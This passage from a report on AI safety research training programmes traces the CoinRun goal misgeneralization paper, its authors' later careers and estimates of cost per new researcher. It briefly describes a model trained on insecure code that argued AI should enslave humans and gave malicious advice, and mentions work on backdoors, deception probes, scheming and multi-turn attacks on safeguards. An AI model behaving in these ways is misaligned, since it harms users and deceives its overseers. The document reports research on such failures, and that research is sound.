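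| How should an agent balance objectives that conflict? | A research mentor | New method ahead of an older one in one test game |
| Can a pessimistic agent learn safely by asking a mentor? | A research mentor | Success in a small gridworld |

Only the coin team had a paper by then, but the other projects were not failures. The team working on conflicting objectives planned to submit to a workshop and a journal, and the camp's organisers later listed a paper on that approach, alongside the one on goal misgeneralization, among important publications by former participants.

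The last team in the table is the most useful comparison. It took its question from a 2020 theory paper by Cohen and Hutter, and Cohen mentored the team. The agent in that paper could run only in very simple environments, so the team had to invent a more practical algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the average reward that will follow an action. The team's algorithm instead estimated a low quantile, a figure that the real reward will probably exceed, and chose actions by that. The agent learned to do better than the mentor it could ask for help, gradually stopped asking, and never stepped off the cliffs around the grid. This is a good result for four months, but balancing a pole on a cart, a standard control problem, required a different kind of network and more time than the camp allowed.

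Good mentors and clear questions were fairly common at the camp. The coin project stood out because it needed no new method. A comparison of six teams can only suggest that this mattered, and luck would explain the pattern nearly as well, because the coin team could not have known that CoinRun agents would fail so visibly.

### Fourteen months from preprint to conference

The demonstration was the easy part of the project. The ICML version added to the first preprint much of what academic readers would want from a paper.

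David Krueger, who joined during that time, did much of the writing. He also proposed the experiment with different cheese regions, which took more computing than ten CoinRun runs. Orseau's gridworld calculation came even later. Sharkey also had support from Germany's national research foundation.

Four months of part-time work produced a result that other alignment researchers found convincing, but getting it through peer review at a main conference took more than a year and the help of an academic who knew how to frame it. A beginner who hopes to copy the project can therefore treat convincing researchers and publishing at a main conference as separate goals. The maze team went from forum posts to a paper in about seven months.

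### What the authors did next

Several people from these projects now hold senior positions in alignment research. In most cases, the sources don't show whether the projects helped them get there.

Sharkey moved furthest into interpretability. He was a research engineer at the AI company Conjecture, where he used sparse autoencoders, networks meant to split another network's activations into separate meaningful features. He then co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and was its chief strategy officer. He is now a principal investigator at the interpretability company Goodfire, according to MATS's page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. His team works on parameter decomposition, which breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations.

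The CoinRun work fits Lee Sharkey's career well. His MATS profile, *Lee Sharkey*, lists the goal misgeneralization paper among his past research, and his forum page, also titled *Lee Sharkey*, lists his main interests as interpretability and inner alignment, the two subjects of his camp year. But his grant for analysing artificial agents dates from 2020, before the coin experiment, so the project can't have been the source of that interest.

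Daniel Braun, who was on Sharkey's simulator team, took nearly the same path. His page *About me* lists work on how game agents' networks produce their behaviour, then a job at Conjecture, then Apollo Research, where he was a founding member and lead engineer. In his case there is slight evidence that the camp helped, because former participants who answered Holton and Yagudin's survey named Apollo among the projects they had gone on to do with people from the camp. This suggests that meeting collaborators was valuable, whatever they were studying at the time.

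Jacob Pfau moved from games to language models. He began a philosophy master's at Edinburgh in September 2021 and a doctorate at New York University in autumn 2022, according to his résumé, *Jacob Pfau*. In the first year of his doctorate, he was trying to demonstrate cases where language models fail to generalize honestly, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's page *Jacob Pfau*. This is similar to the camp project but with a different kind of model, although the page doesn't connect the two. According to MATS's profile *Jacob Pfau*, he later became a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, working on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. In 2026 he joined the founding team of Resolution, a large non-profit that seeks theoretical as well as experimental grounds for trusting very capable AI.

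Koch's page, written not long after the camp, describes a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, on what it means to treat something as an agent. The 2021 team had set this question aside when it used "objective" informally. Koch was then applying for doctorates in experimental alignment research and presented the camp project as a main achievement, so it evidently served as a credential.

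The bibliography *Lauro Langosco di Langosco* lists Langosco's papers on how networks come to generalize late in training, the limits of training AI with human feedback, and open problems in making language models safe. He had another machine learning paper in 2021, so he wasn't a complete beginner. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* adds a paper by Langosco, Krueger and others on detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. The two kept working together after the project that led to their first joint paper.

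The maze team's research shows that the cheese vector influenced the GPT-2 steering paper that Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid worked on next.

Betley's case looks similar at first but calls for caution. Betley studied goal misgeneralization in 2023 and was lead author of *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper about models that generalize badly. The team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice.

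On their conference slides, Betley and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery" that came out of an earlier paper on whether language models know what behaviour they have learned. They had asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered no. Their account doesn't include the maze project, and neither does MATS's profile of Betley, though the profile mentions ARENA and another fellowship. The profile dates Betley's career change to the same year as the course, so the course may well have helped, but that would be an effect of the course rather than its subject.

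### Counting new researchers

The careers of a few well-known participants are weak evidence of what a programme does for the average one. Holton and Yagudin, of the research firm Arb, tried to measure this for AI Safety Camp. They looked up 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp but nothing before it, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. After excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields, Holton and Yagudin were left with eight (7.9%) who plausibly changed direction because of the camp, and settled on a range of 5–10%.

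To get a cost, they assumed 100 participants a year and took the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000:

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The headline figure of $12,000–30,000 comes from pairing the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate in this table. That pairing makes sense if a better-funded camp produces more researchers per participant. If it doesn't, the range is $6,000–60,000.

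Eight is also a small number, so chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and deciding who "plausibly" changed direction adds more doubt. Their survey gives a lower figure. Four of the 24 people who replied called the camp pivotal, which is four out of 249, or 1.6%, if nobody who didn't reply would have said the same. Counting all 21 of the newly published people instead gives 20.8%. Across that range, the same arithmetic puts the cost per researcher between about $2,900 and $187,500.

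Readers also had reason to question the assessment's independence. The camp's organisers commissioned it, paid $10,000 for it and could comment on it before publication, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton, who did most of the work, had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by the result. The assessment includes its calculations, so sceptics can redo them with other assumptions.

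In a reply, MATS disputed what the assessment counts. MATS sees much of its value in speeding up people who would have entered the field anyway, and a count of converts leaves them out. Converts are also hard to credit to one programme. Another commenter had left a job, spent four months on a camp project, gone on to MATS and then lived on grants as an independent researcher. Either programme could claim this person, so adding their totals together could count the same researcher twice.

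Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. When somebody asked how the camp compared with other programmes in years of research per million dollars, Holton first estimated 333 years, assuming ten years of work from each new researcher. The figure fell to about 75 after a reader pointed out that the comparison discounted future work by 20% a year and gave engineers much less weight than scientists. Holton added that it would halve if people took three years to get started.

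Counting researchers also gives each one equal weight. Holton and Yagudin name Lucius Bushnaq as the most influential of those who called the camp pivotal. He now works at Goodfire and mentors at MATS alongside Sharkey. One such person may matter more than the other seven or eight combined, and Holton and Yagudin say they couldn't measure the quality of anyone's research.

The CoinRun team's paper is one of the camp's best-known products, but it adds nothing to the 7.9% because that figure excludes work from camp projects. Sharkey and Koch were already doing safety research when they arrived, so a strict count of people the camp brought into the field should also exclude them. The camp mainly gave them collaborators and a reason to finish a project.

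The evidence from ARENA is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In O'Rourke and McDougall's exit survey, 13 of 16 respondents strongly agreed that they had made more valuable connections in the field. Nine of the 15 who answered about their final projects strongly agreed that the projects had given them a clearer idea of independent research and left them better prepared for it. One participant had already found a job, at OpenAI. The respondents were at the end of an enjoyable course, and their answers can't show what they would have done without it.

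### What newcomers work on now

Newcomers have largely moved to language models. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists teams that studied how these models plan ahead, why they rely on punctuation marks, how well they update beliefs on new evidence, and how attackers can weaken their safeguards over several messages. Other teams campaigned for a pause in AI development or designed a course on legal liability. The camp had also grown, from six teams in 2021 to well over twenty.

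ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists similar projects from a programme in Cambridge. One fellow worked on steering several behaviours of a language model at once, using a method developed from the one Turner's team tried in the maze. Another studied models' tendency to scheme.

The advantages that helped the CoinRun team still apply. Instead of Procgen and a maze agent, a 2025 team could download GPT-2 or one of Google's small Gemma models, along with tools that other researchers had already trained for examining their internals. One team tested whether linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, can detect deception. It started at the beginning of January and submitted to a workshop in mid-February. The CoinRun team had needed most of its camp to get that far.

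Some of the older ideas reappear in new settings. One 2025 team tested whether language models can do science by putting them in invented worlds with randomized laws, so that they couldn't rely on memory. Procgen generates new levels for the same reason. Another team worked on limiting how hard an agent pursues a proxy objective, to reduce the damage when the proxy is wrong.

Small games are also still in use, but the player is now often a language model, as in the text versions of DeepMind's gridworlds that came out of the SPAR programme in 2026. Researchers at Cambridge still trained agents from scratch in mazes for that year's study of colour and shape. Each run took little compute, so they could control the training history of nearly 300 agents. Language models of any interesting size are still far too expensive for most students to use on questions that need hundreds of complete training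 runs.

The requirements for the next step have risen. Sharkey and Bushnaq normally expect applicants to their MATS stream to have done some interpretability research already, and look for people who know mathematics well beyond the basics and can train models on several GPUs. A small project with public results is enough to show interest, so something like Betley's week-long maze project would still count. They also value a record of finishing projects, which favours completing a modest experiment over drafting an ambitious one.

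They also ask for experience with AI coding agents. These agents could do much of the work that took up Andrews's four weeks, but a newcomer would still need to know which experiment is worth running. Resolution's founders want to automate much of alignment research, but they think current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They think people acquire that judgement through long experience and close mentoring. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire anyone who still needs much of that mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that competing for experienced researchers may leave beginners with fewer opportunities.
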